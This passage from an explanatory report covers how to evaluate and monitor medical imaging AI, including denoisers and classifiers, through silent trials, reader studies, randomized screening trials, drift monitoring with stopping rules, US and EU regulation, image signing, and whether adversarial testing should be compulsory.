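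*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses kidney ultrasound to predict which infants have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

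A change in image format is easy to overlook, and a test on stored research images would not have revealed it. A denoiser faces the same risk. If the hospital's software rescales or compresses images before they reach the denoiser, their noise may no longer resemble the noise in its training data.

### Reader studies and trials

A silent trial cannot show how doctors will respond to the system's output. To study this, researchers have the same doctors read the same cases with and without the system, as Taib and colleagues did with British breast screening readers. The AI was wrong in almost half of the cases, so they could measure the effect of its errors with few readers, but the results cannot show its net effect in a screening programme, where the AI is wrong in a much smaller share of cases.

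A reader study of a denoiser should also include the original scans. In a study by Njølstad and colleagues, radiologists missed far more small liver lesions on denoised low-dose scans than on standard-dose scans, even though the standard-dose scans were noisier. Comparing denoisers only at the low dose would not have shown this.

The strongest evidence comes from randomized trials. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those the AI rated riskiest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

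Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. In 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% the researchers had allowed.

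The trial provides good evidence for the AI product and type of mammography machine it used. It provides much weaker evidence for the same product used with another type of machine or on denoised images. The trial also didn't test adversarial attacks.

### Monitoring, with a rule for stopping

Even a successful trial shows only how the system performed at the time. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to detect changes in incoming images, using chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. It found that tracking a classifier's performance did not reliably detect the change. One alternative it tested used an autoencoder to compare new images with old ones. Detection depended heavily on the number of images.

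A clinic needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop using the system. In the earlier screening example, the programme examines 10,000 people a year, or about 190 a week, and the classifier flags about 20 of those 190. A sensible rule might be to pause the system if the classifier flags more than 35 people in a week, which would hardly ever happen by chance. A threefold jump like the one de Vries and colleagues found would mean about 60 flags a week, so the clinic would pause the system in the first week.

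Monitoring the number of flags would not catch a loss of sensitivity, which barely changes that number. To detect such a loss, the clinic could check the last 100 confirmed cancers and pause the classifier if it missed 19 or more. At the expected sensitivity of 90%, this rule would pause the classifier by chance about 0.5% of the time. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the rule would catch it 99.5% of the time. But with 60 cancers a year, collecting 100 cases takes 20 months.

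Two quicker checks can help. Running the system on a fixed set of old scans after each software update would reveal many software faults but not scanner faults. Scanning a plastic test object every week could reveal scanner faults, though the object is much simpler than a patient. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off, and the clinic needs enough radiologists to work without it.

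### A new denoiser makes a new system

Clinical evidence applies to the whole chain of scanner, settings, denoiser, classifier and threshold. Changing the denoiser changes every image the classifier receives, even if the new denoiser has a lower pixel error. Kansal and colleagues' denoiser, for example, restored one classifier's performance but made another nearly useless. A lower radiation dose or a scanner software upgrade can also produce images outside the tested range.

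Four scanner models, two dose settings and three denoiser strengths make 24 processing chains, too many to run a trial for each. It is more practical to run the old and new chains on the same scans, count the changed diagnoses for each disease, and have radiologists review them. If the new chain passes, it can run silently before it replaces the old one. A large change, such as halving the dose, calls for a new reader study. Any claim of adversarial robustness also has to be tested with a new adaptive attack, because the old attack was computed from the old denoiser's gradient.

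### Rules in the United States

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final guidance, issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from June 2025. It recommends how manufacturers should design secure devices and what security documents they should submit before sale. The recommendations are not binding. However, according to MedDeviceGuide, a consultancy site, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires processes that give reasonable assurance of a device's cybersecurity, along with a list of its software components.

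The guidance closest to this subject, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It covers the design, testing and maintenance of AI devices, and lists model evasion, another name for adversarial attack, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the agency's lower-priority B-list. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (October 2026), Taylor reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, so the final version may come soon.

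*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA has also finished its guidance on planned changes to AI software. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need one. Similar guidance for devices in general was still on the fiscal 2026 list of guidance to be completed.

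Such a plan suits a company that sells a denoiser and a classifier together. It works less well when they come from different companies, because the classifier's maker does not control when the scanner's maker updates its denoiser. The hospital may then be the only party that knows the classifier is receiving images from an updated denoiser.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats corruption and attacks separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which would include a noisy scan. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

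Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness without specifying a number, a perturbation budget or a type of attack. Instead, it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Because the type of attack is unspecified, a manufacturer could run only static attacks and call the result appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and difficulties in applying them. The American documents set no numerical threshold for robustness either.

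The AI Act applies in addition to medical device law. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. A product already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling an old classifier without meeting Article 15. Whether a new denoiser counts as a significant change will probably depend on the product.

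The amendment may also narrow the requirements themselves. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit duplicate duties, possibly including some in Article 15. These limits must not reduce overall protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

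### Protecting the images

A hospital can prevent some attacks without making the classifier more robust. The scanner can compute a short code, called a hash, from each image file and sign it with a secret key. The receiving computer then recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing one pixel by a single grey level changes the hash, so this check detects even perturbations that no radiologist could see.

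A denoiser changes nearly every pixel, which invalidates the scanner's signature. The denoising software should therefore check that signature first, then sign its own output and keep the original image. A signature proves only that nobody altered the image after signing. It does not address noise, and a dishonest clinic that controls its own scanner may be able to alter images before they are signed.

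Access controls limit who can change an image or send one to the classifier. They also make it harder to submit the hundreds of queries that an attacker without the model's parameters may need. Logs should record each image's hash, the versions of the denoiser and classifier, and the output. If a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the hospital can rerun the same versions and find out whether somebody altered the image, an update changed the answer, or the classifier made a mistake.

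The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) endorsed cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments, published in August 2025. The guidelines cover access control, device security and recovery after an attack, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), four co-authors who presented the guidelines at a 2026 meeting recommended overlapping physical, technical and administrative safeguards, and one warned against loading images from discs or USB drives without checking them. He also listed AI as another risk, partly because it can add or remove artefacts during reconstruction. Hardner (2026), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*, highlights the guidelines' warning that an outside AI or cloud service can become a single point of failure.

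Most of this advice concerns stolen data and ransomware. That focus is reasonable because American healthcare organisations suffered 460 ransomware attacks in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by Healthcare in Europe, while altered scans remain mostly a laboratory finding.

In May 2026 the ACR also approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, developed with SIIM. In it, the ACR asks hospitals to keep a list of their AI tools, test them locally before use and monitor them for declining performance, according to Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026). The ICE Community describes a related ACR registry, Assess-AI, that helps hospitals with this monitoring. A hospital that uses a denoiser should list it as well as the classifier.

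### Should every device undergo adversarial testing?

The best argument for compulsory testing by manufacturers is that they have everything they need to do it, and nobody else can easily do it. A hospital usually lacks the classifier's parameters, so it cannot run a white-box attack, and its records are unlikely to reveal a real attack. Voluntary testing has also been poor, since most studies of autoencoder defences in medical imaging used only static attacks.

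Opponents of a single rule for adversarial testing can argue that devices differ too much. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the industry groups AdvaMed and MDMA made a similar objection to the FDA's draft guidance. They said the guidance focused on complex devices and called for a more tailored approach, though they were not discussing adversarial testing specifically. Software that only sorts a radiologist's queue poses less risk than software that makes decisions on its own. Manufacturers might also save more patients by spending money on testing at other hospitals instead of testing against attacks.

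A compulsory pass mark for robustness could do harm, because adversarial training, one of the few defences that hold up under strong attack, makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. If meeting the pass mark lowered the screening programme's sensitivity by five percentage points, the programme would miss three more cancers for every 10,000 people screened, even if nobody attacked it. Developers could also easily prepare for a standard list of attacks, so a weak defence could pass.

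These are good objections to a pass mark but weaker ones to a duty to test and publish the results. A reasonable rule would require every manufacturer to explain who might attack its device and what would happen if they succeeded. Adaptive testing would be compulsory where no doctor checks the output, where the person supplying the images could gain from a wrong answer, or where the manufacturer claims a denoiser protects against attacks. For a tool that only reorders a queue, the written explanation and tests on poor-quality scans would usually be enough.
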